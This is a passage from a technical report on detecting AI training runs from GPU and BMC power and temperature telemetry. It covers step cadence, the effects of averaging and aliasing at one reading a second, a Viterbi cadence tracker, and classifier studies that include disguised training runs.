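The Llama run drew almost the same power as the GPU stress test, which involves no training. ResNet with small batches drew 41% less than the Llama run, although both were training. Power level is therefore a poor indicator of training. Total energy also varied for the same task. Both ResNet runs went through the dataset 200 times, but the small-batch run used 123 kilowatt-hours and the other used 30.

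Latif and colleagues took one reading a minute. At one training step per second, about 60 steps pass between readings, so their results show the height of the power plateau but not the rhythm of the steps.

Patel and colleagues captured the power pattern with faster measurements, taking readings every 100 milliseconds from a server with eight A100s while it trained three language models. GPT-NeoX and Flan-T5 peaked above the GPUs' TDP, while the smaller RoBERTa stayed below it. In Azure's production clusters, they found that inference used at most about 80% of the power set aside for it and training about 90%. A later study by much the same group, which Vercellino and colleagues summarize, put the unused margin at about 21% for inference and 3% for training. Individual servers peaked in both kinds of cluster, but the peaks coincided only in training.

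The strongest public evidence from a very large run comes from Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, who published power readings from a production training job on racks of H100 servers. Most of the energy in the fluctuations lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Outsiders can do little more with the recording because, as Vercellino and colleagues point out, it covers only a few minutes and shows relative power instead of watts.

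Vercellino and colleagues published power data from servers with four H100s each at a US national laboratory. They sampled power ten times a second while fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers. The standard deviation of total power grew in proportion to the number of servers. If each server's power had varied independently, going from 2 to 16 servers would have raised it only about 2.8-fold, so the result is consistent with GPUs working in lockstep. However, the standard deviation covers the entire session, including the slow start, so it isn't a clean test of the cadence.

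The same group also measured inference. A server running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 leveled off at about 2.8 to 2.9 kilowatts under heavy demand, out of a maximum of 3.52. In simulations of whole data centers based on the group's measurements, one full of training and fine-tuning jobs peaked at 73% of its rated power and one full of inference at 80%. Patel and colleagues found the reverse at Azure. One likely reason for the difference is that the fine-tuning program kept moving data between the GPUs and CPU memory, which left the GPUs waiting. Which kind of work draws more power evidently depends on the software and how busy the servers are.

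### Plateaus, pauses and restarts

A training run also has slower features, which last from seconds to weeks. It begins with a start-up period while the program loads the model and data. In the recordings by Wang and colleagues, this period had two stretches of fairly flat power before the steps began. It lasted about three minutes in Vercellino and colleagues' Llama 2 job. A large run then typically continues for days or weeks at high average power.

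The program interrupts this plateau to save checkpoints, copies of the model from which it can resume after a failure. Computing largely stops during a save, and Wang and colleagues found that power dropped each time and stayed near the level of a GPU that is active but has no work. Checkpoints usually come at regular intervals, so they add a second, much slower rhythm. Steady inference has no equivalent, because its power swings between prefill and decode without returning to idle.

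Many programs also pause training at intervals to test the model, which can cause conspicuous changes in power. When Vercellino and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on 16 servers, total power moved between about 12 and 48 kilowatts during the tests. The tests consisted of generating images, which is inference, so an ordinary training run can include periods of inference.

Failures produce the most abrupt changes in power. If one GPU breaks in a synchronized job, the others cannot continue, and the job has to restart from the last checkpoint. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centers and the grid, describes ramps of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a large job starts, saves a checkpoint or recovers from a fault.

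Inference for the public tends to follow the working day instead. In Vercellino and colleagues' simulation, which used request patterns from Azure, power rose after 9 a.m. and declined after 10 p.m. This pattern faded as the servers became busier, because they ran near their limit most of the time. A plateau that lasts all night is therefore consistent with training, but an inference cluster running near its limit could also produce one.

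### Other work with a similar rhythm

Any program in which many GPUs repeatedly compute and exchange data can produce a power pattern like that of training. Scientific simulations often work this way. A weather model, for instance, can divide the atmosphere among GPUs. Each GPU simulates its region for a short interval, passes the values at the region's borders to neighboring GPUs, and starts the next interval.

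Inference power can also be periodic. Wang and colleagues ran tests that kept a fixed number of requests in progress. Each set of requests started together and finished at about the same time, and then a new set began, so the power pattern repeated with a period close to the time needed to answer one request. At 50 tokens a second per request, 50-token replies would give a period of about one second, similar to a training step, and 500-token replies would give a period of about ten seconds. Ordinary chat traffic is too mixed to produce this pattern, but a company that runs a fixed set of test questions or labels millions of documents could come close. Kimpson and colleagues also name prefill-only servers as a possible source of a training-like cycle.

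Hardware can also create a rhythm in the power draw. On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a fluctuation between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's own power-control loop. It appeared whenever the load varied, but not when the card was idle or under constant load. This range overlaps with the frequencies Ko and Zhu give for fine-tuning, so it could mislead someone watching a single GPU. It should matter less for a whole cluster, because each card's control loop runs independently and the fluctuations mostly cancel. Dominion also traced an oscillation of nearly 15 Hz that lasted about two hours to a data center's backup power units, but that is far too fast to be mistaken for a training step.

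Kimpson and colleagues tested how serious the confusion could be by simulating five kinds of work that leave a model's weights unchanged:

- a full training step whose result the program throws away;
- the calculation of gradients without an update;
- a repeating program unrelated to AI;
- a power-control oscillation;
- inference requests that arrive in regular waves.

They then applied three detection methods that perfectly separated simulated training from ordinary inference. When set to flag 1% of ordinary inference, each method labeled at least 97% of the recordings of all five as training. Some of this follows from the design of the simulation. For example, the discarded training step used the same power model as real training, so no method could have told them apart. The results still show that a steady cadence is evidence of repetitive, synchronized computing, which need not be training.

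### Training without a steady cadence

Reinforcement learning may lack the usual rhythm of training. A language model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, so if that takes up most of the time, most of the run should look like decode, with bursts of training in between. A run that generated answers for nine minutes and then trained for one would have a clear rhythm for only a tenth of the time.

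Developers can also generate and train at the same time on separate groups of GPUs. The training group should then have a normal cadence, while the generating group's power should resemble that of an inference service. A meter on the whole building would record a mixture of the two, but readings from individual servers could separate them. Ko and Zhu's model does not cover either arrangement.

Low-communication training also changes the pattern. The developer divides the GPUs into groups that each train alone for many steps and only occasionally combine their results, so the groups can drift out of step with each other. With 16 equal groups at random points in their cycles, total power would typically swing a quarter as much as it would if the groups were in step. BMC readings are more useful than total power here, because each server still follows its group's cycle. If the groups are so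 small that their gradients travel only over NVLink, the exchanges should be short, and the dips might be hard to see even on one server.

Adapter training, in which the developer changes only a small set of added weights, weakens a different part of the pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp found that LoRA, a common adapter method, shortens the trace of the optimizer update because it changes far fewer weights. The forward and backward passes and any wait for other GPUs remain.

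Fully asynchronous training changes the power pattern the most. GPUs update the weights without waiting for one another, which removes the shared pause that produces the large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues note that such methods can make training less accurate or less stable, so developers have a reason to avoid them whether or not they want to hide the training run.

Kimpson and colleagues included an "asynchronous" run in their simulations, and their three methods recognized between 47% and 100% of its recordings as training. They created it by making the cadence of one run wander and slip, but all the simulated GPUs still sped up and slowed down together. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well the methods would recognize a run whose GPUs compute and pause at different times.

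## What one-second readings preserve of that pattern

When a training step and the gap between BMC readings both last about a second, the readings can distort the run's periodic swings. Readings that average over time can smooth the swings away, and readings taken too far apart show them at the wrong frequency.

### How averaging weakens the cadence

A meter that averages over τ seconds multiplies the size of an oscillation of frequency f by

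|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

The factor is close to 1 when the averaging time is much shorter than one cycle. It is 0 when the averaging time equals one cycle, because every reading then covers one whole peak and one whole trough, so they are all the same.

The H100 in the earlier example draws 700 watts for 70% of each step and 490 watts for the rest. If its cadence is 0.9 Hz, the sine component at that frequency has an amplitude of about 108 watts. Averaging over 0.1 seconds reduces the amplitude to 107 watts, over 0.5 seconds to 76, and over a full second to only 12. The table shows the share of the amplitude that remains at this and three other cadences.

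| Averaging time | 0.2 Hz | 0.4 Hz | 0.9 Hz | 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 0.5 s | 98% | 94% | 70% | 64% |
| 1 s | 94% | 76% | 11% | 0% |

A one-second average therefore does little harm to a run whose steps take five seconds, and almost erases one whose steps take about one.

### How slow sampling creates a false cadence

Now suppose the meter does no averaging, but the verifier reads it only once a second. The 0.9 Hz oscillation completes nine-tenths of a cycle between readings. The readings are the same as if it had moved back a tenth of a cycle, so the verifier sees a false 0.1 Hz oscillation that repeats every ten seconds.

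Regular readings can represent only frequencies up to half the sampling rate, a limit known as the Nyquist frequency. At one reading a second, the limit is 0.5 Hz, and anything faster appears as a frequency below that, an effect called aliasing. A cadence of 1.1 Hz appears as 0.1 Hz, and a cadence of exactly 1 Hz looks like constant power.

Aliasing changes the apparent frequency of the power swing but not its amplitude. In the H100 example, the false wave still has an amplitude of 108 watts if the readings are instantaneous, but averaging each reading over one second reduces it to 12 watts.

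A verifier could work out the true cadence by changing the polling interval. At one reading every 1.2 seconds, a 0.9 Hz cadence would appear at 0.07 Hz and a 1.1 Hz cadence at 0.27 Hz, while a real 0.1 Hz oscillation would still appear at 0.1 Hz. This method would require instantaneous readings and well-controlled timing.

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) produced both effects on real hardware in *Part-time Power Measurements*. They ran a load that switched on and off with a period of about 100 milliseconds, matching the interval at which the GPU updates its power reading. An RTX 3090, a gaming card that averages over the whole interval, reported constant power halfway between the high and low levels. An A100 averages over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, and its reading drifted slowly up and down because the load's period was not exactly 100 milliseconds. A one-second average would flatten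 the power swings of a one-second training step, as the RTX 3090's averaging did here.

### What the GPU's own readings average

Software on the host can get two kinds of power reading from an H100. Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" reading covers 25 milliseconds of every 100, while the "average" reading covers the past second. The instant reading preserves nearly all of a 0.9 Hz swing in power, and the average reading preserves 11%.

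The averaging period of the H100's Redfish field is undocumented. If the field reports the same one-second average, the BMC receives almost nothing of a typical cadence, however often it polls.

The GB200's "instantaneous" power may also be an average. Its configuration sets the averaging interval to 0, which selects the default interval, according to a comment in OpenBMC's sensor code. The comment doesn't give the default's length. The code stores the interval in whole seconds, so any other setting would average over at least one second.

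BMC developers also have ordinary reasons to prefer smooth power readings. In the OpenBMC code change *wspoon* (2018), an IBM engineer removed the GPU power sensors from one server's BMC software because the readings were close to instantaneous and could show "a lot of peaks and valleys". He considered these undesirable to display, but a verifier looking for training would want to keep them.

### Tracking a cadence that drifts

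Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for power readings from a whole-facility meter, though it works on any regularly sampled power recording. Because a real cadence drifts, the detector is built to find an oscillation whose frequency changes gradually. The technique, Viterbi tracking, comes from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves.

The detector subtracts the average power and cuts the recording into 16-second frames, each overlapping the next by half. A five-minute recording gives 36 frames. It then calculates each frame's spectrum, which shows how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency. The search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 bins, each 0.0625 Hz wide.

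The next step is to measure how far each bin stands out from the others in its frame:

L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j)

Here S(k, j) is the strength of bin k in frame j, and M(j) is the median strength across the search range in that frame. A contrast L of 1 means the bin is about 2.7 times as strong as the median. Because the detector compares each bin only with the median of its own frame, a general rise in power does not look like a cadence.

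The detector then chooses one bin in each frame, which gives a path through the recording. A path earns the contrast of every bin it visits and pays a penalty whenever it changes frequency. The score of the recording is that of the best path:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the bin the path occupies in frame j, and λ, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1, is the penalty for moving by one bin. Following a drifting cadence raises a path's score only if the cadence is strong enough to outweigh the penalty for moving. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but the program can find the best one with fewer than 20,000 comparisons because at each frame it keeps only the best path to each bin.

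Finally, the detector compares V with a threshold. Even a recording without training has a best path, but that path only connects chance fluctuations and scores low. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold by simulating recordings from facilities that ran inference instead of a large training run, then choosing the value that only 1% of those recordings exceeded. In one example, an inference recording scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

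### Results against an operator who does not hide

Kimpson and colleagues tested the tracker on 400 simulated five-minute recordings. The main workload was a large training run in half of them and inference in the other half, and it took 90% of the facility's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest in both groups, so the tracker had to distinguish a strong cadence from several weak ones.

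At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected every training run when the cadence typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test based on a single sharp peak in the spectrum detected 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz. A near-optimal test given the exact average spectra of both groups detected every run, so lacking those spectra reduced the tracker's detection rate only slightly.

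These numbers depend heavily on the simulation. The model of training power uses Ko and Zhu's published values, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the model of inference power themselves and had no measured recordings to check it against. They treated power draw during token generation as random noise between 0.1 and 4 Hz, so the false-alarm rate doesn't account for inference whose power draw rises and falls at regular intervals.

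The false-alarm rate is also imprecise, since 1% of 200 recordings is only two. The true rate for the simulated facility could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to more than 3%. Even at 1%, a facility doing only permitted work would trigger about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. A verifier would therefore need to combine many recordings before accusing anyone.

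### The slowest meter that works

Kimpson and colleagues then repeated the test with slower meters. The tracker worked well when the meters took at least two readings a second and averaged power over half a second or less. With 20 readings a second, it detected 94% of runs with a half-second average but only 32% with a one-second average. With no averaging, it detected nearly every run at two readings a second but only 33% at one reading a second.

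Two readings a second can represent frequencies only up to 1 Hz, and half of the simulated cadences were above that limit. The tracker still detected them because they appeared as lower frequencies within its search range. Many commercial meters prevent this aliasing with a filter that removes everything above the limit. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the search range, twice the highest frequency in it.

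The same folding explains most of the failure at one reading a second, when the tracker can search only from 0.3 to 0.5 Hz. Cadences of 0.5 to 0.7 Hz and 1.3 to 1.5 Hz fold into that window. They make up 40% of the simulated range, close to the 33% that the tracker detected. The others fold to below 0.3 Hz, outside the window. A tracker built for slow readings could search there, but it would have to separate the false cadence from ordinary slow changes in demand.

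A BMC that reads power once a second, as the OCP draft requires, therefore samples too slowly for this tracker. If each reading is also a one-second average, as it may be on the H100, the averaging window is too long as well. A verifier with only such readings shouldn't expect to find a one-second cadence, and failing to find one would be no evidence that a server is not training.

Runs with steps longer than about two seconds are an exception. Their cadence is below 0.5 Hz, so one-second readings can represent it correctly, and even averaging over one second preserves most of the swing. Choukse and colleagues reported swings that repeated as slowly as once every tens of seconds, so some large jobs fall into this group. Detecting the slowest would require longer frames and a search range that extends below 0.3 Hz.

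### Faster readings without the host

The GPU's power sensor is fast enough for the tracker, and so is the GB200's controller, which polls the sensor every 150 milliseconds. The bottleneck is between the BMC and the verifier. A verifier could try requesting readings more often than the guaranteed once a second. The BMC could also store the fast readings and send them in batches, or run the tracker itself and report only the score, though either BMC change would probably need new firmware.

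Calculating power from the GPU's energy counter avoids the built-in averaging. Reading the counter every 150 milliseconds would preserve 97% of a 0.9 Hz power swing, compared with the usual 11% if it were read once a second.

McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, tested this method on the Frontier supercomputer. They made AMD MI250X GPUs alternate between one second of full load and one second of idling. The GPU's own averaged power reading took a few seconds to climb from idle to full power, so it never showed the whole swing. Power calculated from the energy counter followed the load closely.

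Frontier's servers also have power sensors on the circuit board, outside the GPU package, that measure each GPU separately. These refresh every 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough for the tracker. In a test on 512 GPUs, they often missed changes shorter than about 100 milliseconds. McDaniel and colleagues read the sensors through the host's operating system, so their results don't show whether a management network can deliver the readings at that speed.

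Another option is to add a separate monitoring computer. *DiG* (2018) describes an out-of-band system designed to capture power changes over tens of microseconds, compared with up to a second for IPMI, the older standard for reading BMCs. Its developers installed it on a supercomputer with 45 servers, each with four NVIDIA P100 GPUs, according to *Online Anomaly Detection in HPC Systems* (2019). Every server had a power sensor at its plug and a single-board computer to read it. The system shows that one reading a second is server manufacturers' choice rather than a physical limit. The drawback is that a verifier would have to install hardware in every server.

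### What remains at one reading a second

Slow sampling barely affects the estimate of average power. If the H100 in the example gives instantaneous readings at random points in its training step, an hour of one-second readings would estimate its 637-watt average to within about 3 watts, apart from calibration error. The estimate would be wrong only if polling stayed exactly synchronized with the training step, so that every reading fell in the same part of the step.

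*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) tested a related measure on a GB200. The measure uses tensor-core activity and clock speed to estimate the share of the GPU's arithmetic capacity in use. The test compared one-second data from a 50-minute recording with readings up to 30 seconds apart. Even at 30 seconds, the estimate of about 55% was within 0.22 percentage points of the one-second estimate in 95% of cases.

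One-second readings preserve the variability only if each one is close to instantaneous. About 70% of the H100's readings would then lie near 700 watts and 30% near 490, with a standard deviation of 96 watts. Their spread would be correct, even though their order would be misleading. One-second averages would cluster around 637 watts. The GB200's software can also publish each GPU's peak power over Redfish, according to the log for OpenBMC's *nvidia-gpu* code. A peak well above the average shows that power swings between readings, but not how often it does.

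A wide spread alone does not identify training, since inference power varies too. Rahman and Tajdari used average levels, variability, cumulative energy and autocorrelation, which compares a series of readings with a delayed copy of itself. Their program reached 98.2% accuracy with in-band readings taken once a second. Autocorrelation can detect an aliased rhythm as easily as a real one, so a false ten-second wave could still help a program recognize training, even though it gives the wrong length for the training step.

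One-second readings clearly show the slower features of a run. A three-minute start-up contains 180 readings, and a plateau that lasts for days contains hundreds of thousands. The readings also easily capture the rhythm of tests run on the model during training. In the Llama 2 jobs that Vercellino and colleagues measured, these tests ran every 48 training steps, which was about every 12 minutes on two servers and every six minutes on 16.

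### Comparing many GPUs

Summing readings from many GPUs can reveal a pattern too weak to see on one. Across N GPUs, synchronized swings in the total grow in proportion to N, while independent swings grow only as √N because their variances add. Summing therefore improves the ratio of shared signal to independent noise by a factor of √N.

Suppose one-second averaging reduces the cadence's power swing to 12 watts per GPU, and each GPU's power also fluctuates independently by 40 watts. On a single GPU, the noise is more than three times the signal. Summed over the eight GPUs of one server, the signal is 96 watts and the noise is 113 watts. Over 1,024 GPUs, the signal is 12.3 kilowatts and the noise is 1.3 kilowatts.

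Adding up readings from different BMCs works only if they were taken at the same moment. Each BMC polls on its own schedule, and if the polling times are spread evenly over a second, adding up the readings has the same effect as another one-second average. That would shrink the 12 watts per GPU to little more than 1 watt.

The verifier can avoid that loss by calculating a spectrum for each server and then averaging the spectra. A 0.9 Hz cadence produces the same false 0.1 Hz wave on every server, no matter when polling began, so the peaks in the spectra line up even though the readings are out of step. The BMCs must all poll at the same interval, because a server polled every 1.05 seconds would show the wave at about 0.05 Hz.

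Clocks that disagree by a second hardly matter for slower changes. When a synchronized job starts, saves a checkpoint or restarts after a failure, the power of all its GPUs changes within seconds. A verifier could estimate how many GPUs one job occupies by grouping servers whose power repeatedly falls and recovers together. That estimate would help distinguish one large run from many small ones.

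The daily cycle of chatbot traffic, a software update or a new power cap can also change readings across many servers at once. Repeated, abrupt pauses across the same group of servers are better evidence of one synchronized job than a shared daily rise and fall, but a scientific simulation that periodically saves its progress would look much the same as a training job.

### What temperature adds

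Temperature follows power, but slowly, because the chip and its heat sink take time to warm up and cool down. A simple model has one time constant, the time needed to complete 63% of a change. It reduces an oscillation of frequency f by

1 / √(1 + (2πfT)²)

where T is the time constant.

These estimates use illustrative, unmeasured values: a time constant of 20 seconds and a settled temperature rise of 0.05 °C per watt. The 108-watt swing at 0.9 Hz would change the temperature by only about 0.05 °C, far less than the one-degree resolution of nvidia-smi. If power fell from 637 to 100 watts for a one-minute checkpoint, the GPU would cool by about 26 °C. Temperature readings therefore show starts, long pauses and plateaus, but not individual training steps.

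Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, measured this slow response on an A40, a data center GPU. They ran several language models for 120 seconds each, starting at 28 °C, and took about seven readings a second through the host. The temperature climbed throughout each recording, at a rate that depended on model size. Every run was inference, so the experiment does not show that temperature can separate training from inference. However, programs trained on the power and temperature recordings identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy, which qualifies the claim that such readings protect privacy.

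A slow wave in temperature, unlike one in power readings, is very unlikely to be an alias, because the slow thermal response smooths out fast swings before they are sampled. Under the same assumptions, a real 0.1 Hz power oscillation of 108 watts would move the temperature by about 0.4 °C, compared with 0.05 °C for a 0.9 Hz oscillation aliased to 0.1 Hz in the power readings. This difference would be hard to see on one GPU with whole-degree readings. Averaging over many GPUs might be enough to tell the two apart, as long as changes in fan speed, coolant or room temperature did not mask the difference.

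## Telling training from other work with a classifier

Kimpson and colleagues' tracker searches for a single feature chosen in advance, the cadence. A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new recordings into categories. It can combine many weak clues, so it is better suited to one-second readings, where the cadence is often missing or distorted.

### Recognizing programs on supercomputers

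The method comes from scientific computing, where operators want to know whether users are running the programs they applied to run. In 2014, for example, researchers used a US National Science Foundation supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency. To detect such misuse, Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tried to identify programs from the electric current drawn by a whole rack of 36 servers.

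Their sensor sat on the rack's power supply, recorded the current 120 times a second, and did not depend on the servers' operating systems or BMCs. The servers had no GPUs and ran benchmark programs that imitate scientific work. The classifier recognized three of the ten programs without error. However, it identified only 3% of the recordings of a fourth program, and when it labeled a recording as a fifth program, it was correct only 17% of the time. It did worst on programs whose current was nearly flat.

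Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the experiment on an IBM server in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, using wall-socket meters that took 200 readings a second. Their classifier scored 98% on the F1 measure, which combines missed cases and false identifications. The score fell to 85% in a second test with different versions of the programs and varying numbers of processes. They had first considered readings from the server's management interface, IPMI, but found them too coarse for any analysis. The readings on a newer IBM model, the AC922, looked more promising.

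The closest precedent for BMC monitoring comes from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built from AC922 servers. *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024) used out-of-band power readings from Summit's servers, supplied once a second. The paper cites OpenBMC's event protocol in describing this data, so the readings probably came through the BMCs. The readings were averaged over ten seconds and over all the servers in a job, which would erase a one-second cadence.

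Software then grouped the jobs by the shape of their power curves, using features such as the number of rises and falls of various sizes. About 60,000 of 200,000 jobs fell into 119 usable groups. A classifier assigned jobs to the right group 86% of the time, or 93% of the time with only 17 groups to choose from.

Summit's results show that slow, out-of-band power readings carry useful information about a job, but not that they identify the kind of work, because the groups came from the power curves. Most machine learning jobs fell into the high-power, compute-intensive groups, but so did most aerodynamics jobs. The classifier also went out of date quickly. After learning from nine months of jobs, it was 92% accurate on the next month's known groups but 49% accurate over the next three months. *Minos* (2026) groups GPU programs in a similar way, by how often and how far their power exceeds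 the TDP. It is also meant for power management, not for detecting training.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to identify which of 26 neural networks each job was training. They used about nine readings a second of GPU power, temperature, utilization and memory. The readings have the same names as those in nvidia-smi, so they were probably collected in-band. With one minute of readings from the middle of a job, the best classifier identified the network correctly 93% of the time. With the first minute, the best accuracy was lower, at 83%, probably because loading data looks similar for every network. Since every job was training, the experiment couldn't test whether the readings distinguish training from inference.

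### Rahman and Tajdari's recordings

Rahman and Tajdari tested that distinction directly in 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models from four chip generations, ranging from a laptop's RTX 4050 to servers with eight A100, H100, H200 or B200 GPUs. Software on the host took the nine NVML readings once a second, over about 117 GPU-hours in total. The paper gives conflicting counts of distinct programs, so the number of runs is a better guide to the size of the experiment.

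| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, language models with up to 70 billion parameters, LoRA |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training programs altered to look like other work |
| Inference | 352 | Language models (264 runs), image classification, speech recognition |
| Other | 185 | Scientific programs, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle GPUs |

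Nearly half of the training runs were disguised, because the researchers spent five rounds alternately improving the disguises and the classifier.

The average run lasted just under three minutes, so the recordings show startup and steady work but not the days-long plateaus of a large run. Each run also used only one server. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many servers to remain distinctive because the servers have to exchange so much data, but they did not test this.

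To check the GPU's power readings, a smart plug measured the whole machine's power at the wall during 49 runs on a desktop computer. In the undisguised runs, wall power rose by about 0.97 watts for every additional watt that NVML reported, so the GPU's readings tracked its consumption well on average. Second-by-second readings were noisier, with a typical error of 38 watts. The comparison also suggests that a BMC that reports only whole-server power could pick up part of the GPU's signal, although the processor and fans would add noise.

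### How the classifier reaches an answer

The software first cuts each recording into windows. In the main test, windows are 30 seconds long and start every 15 seconds. The software then reduces the readings in each window to 166 numbers, called features.

Of these features, 117 are ordinary statistics, 13 for each of the nine readings, including the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and several percentiles. Another 15 are autocorrelations of GPU utilization, power and memory use, at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. The remaining features include the ratio of power to utilization, the growth of memory use, the share of time the GPU is idle and a measure of regular repetition in the power.

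A random forest of 400 decision trees turns the features into a score. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the standard deviation of power exceeds 50 watts. The software trains each tree on a different random sample of the windows and considers only about 13 randomly selected features for each test. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel when the software averages their outputs. This average is the score. It estimates the probability that the GPU is training, and the user decides how high it must be for the software to flag the GPU.

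Rahman and Tajdari also tried logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. It was 89.8% accurate, compared with 98.2% for the forest, so combinations of features evidently matter. For instance, steady high power might indicate training when the GPU's memory is nearly full, but cryptocurrency mining when it is nearly empty.

The version designed for practical use contains two forests. The first uses every feature to classify the work as AI or not. If it is AI, the second classifies it as training or inference, without using the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed. Those levels depend on the GPU and on the size of the AI model, and an operator can adjust them.

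For the main test, the researchers divided the runs into five groups, fitted the classifier to four, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until every group had served as the test. All the windows from one run stayed in the same group. This matters because neighboring windows share half their readings. If one window were in the fitting data and its neighbor in the test, the classifier could score well by memorizing individual runs, without learning what training looks like in general.

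The same problem can arise when a job uses several GPUs. Tang and colleagues' dataset contains about 18,000 GPU recordings from only 3,430 jobs. Unless each job's recordings all go into either the training set or the test set, the test set will contain near-copies of the examples the classifier learned from.

### Accuracy on new runs, programs and GPUs

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly across all the recordings. It recognized 98.9% of the training windows (its recall), and 97.4% of the windows it labeled as training really were training (its precision). It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows of inference or other permitted work (its false-alarm rate). Accuracy was almost the same, 98.15%, with windows of only five seconds, and rose to at most 99% with windows of up to two minutes.

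The paper introduces these figures as results for undisguised work, but they cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include nearly all of the disguised ones. For undisguised work alone, the paper reports 100% accuracy on new runs.

The researchers disguised only training, so every false alarm came from ordinary inference or other ordinary work. One likely explanation is that a classifier fitted to training workloads that resemble inference will also flag some real inference. If so, a verifier who wants to catch disguised training has to accept more false alarms.

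Different ways of holding out data test different abilities:

| Data held out of the fitting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole runs, including disguised training | 98.2% |
| Whole runs, undisguised work only | 100% |
| One undisguised program at a time | 97.6% on average |
| One GPU model at a time | 100% on eight models; 99.4% or 99.8% on the B200 |

The test on undisguised runs is easier than it sounds because most programs ran several times, so the fitting data usually contained other runs of the program being tested. Leaving all of a program's runs out of the fitting data gives a better estimate of how the classifier would handle unfamiliar work. Even then, a 97.6% average could hide a few programs that the classifier nearly always gets wrong.

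The classifier transferred well to GPUs it had not seen. It was least accurate on the B200, for which the paper gives two figures, though the difference between them hardly matters. However, the test used programs that were also in the fitting data, and some of the nine GPU models are closely related, such as the two versions of the A100. Including a variety of hardware in the fitting data was important. Classifiers fitted to a single consumer GPU were often less than 50% accurate on data center GPUs, while those fitted to one data center GPU were always more than 90% accurate on another.

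The selection of permitted work is a bigger limitation. Rahman and Tajdari name inference servers with many simultaneous users, data processing and predictive analytics as notable gaps in their tests. Inference for many users is probably the most common permitted work in a large AI data center. The 3.06% false-alarm rate was therefore measured on a different mix of work from the one a verifier would monitor.

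### Why one reading a second can be enough

The result with five-second windows shows that the classifier doesn't need to measure how often training steps repeat. Five readings are too few to establish that frequency when a step lasts about a second, or to calculate an autocorrelation at 5, 10 or 20 seconds. So most of the information must come from the levels of the readings, their spread and the relationships between them.

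Slow sampling affects those properties much less than it affects the cadence. The properties should change little from one training window to the next but vary with demand during inference. Several features, including idle time and the number of jumps in utilization, are meant to detect gaps in that demand. These features would be less useful on a busy inference server that is rarely idle, which is another reason to test the classifier on production traffic.

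Memory use can also help distinguish training from inference. During inference, a GPU commonly stores two bytes for each weight. During training, it also has to store gradients and the optimizer's running averages, which typically brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 14 gigabytes for inference and 112 for training, not counting working data. However, inference software often reserves most of a GPU's memory in advance, so a full memory doesn't prove that the GPU is being used for training.

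Rahman and Tajdari emphasize that training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, because it adds a backward pass. This is sound, but it doesn't explain how a classifier recognizes training, because the classifier's input is power in watts, with no count of tokens. A GPU drawing 600 watts could be training on some number of tokens a second or running only the forward pass on about three times as many.

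The researchers found that one static measure was not enough to tell training from other work. They calculated the arithmetic intensity (operations per byte of memory traffic) of 286 non-training configurations on an H100. About 35% fell within the range for training, and some prefill work matched training almost exactly. They concluded that a monitor has to follow readings over time, although they did not use the sweep to test whether several static readings together would be enough.

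The researchers credit three kinds of features with catching the hardest cases of disguised training: cumulative energy, the correlation between power and memory use, and the way memory use levels off after a program starts. The paper doesn't rank the readings, so it isn't possible to say which matter most. The chart that its text cites for feature importance shows detection rates for disguised training instead.

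They also suggest that the classifier learned to recognize NVLink traffic between GPUs, and that tensor-core utilization helps separate AI from other work, but neither signal is among the nine readings it received. The classifier may have detected the signals' indirect effects on power and utilization, but the experiment did not test how useful the signals themselves would be.

### Results from power alone

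Rahman and Tajdari do not report a test using only power readings, but a smaller experiment, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, used power alone. Its program learned from training runs of Llama language models and measured how closely other recordings resembled them. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the Llama runs. Inference and training of the ResNet-50 image classifier were farther away, while BERT, an older language model, was near the boundary.

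The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a classifier that learns from language model training alone can recognize the training of a different language model. The classifier put ResNet-50 in a separate category, although it was also being trained. That might be acceptable to a verifier looking for large language models, but not to one looking for all large training runs.

Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy using only the supply current of one H200, but their external probe does not respond to changes slower than 34 Hz, so the result provides little evidence about one-second readings. A power-only classifier also cannot separate training from permitted work with the same power curve, as in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations.

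### Which of the nine readings a BMC can provide

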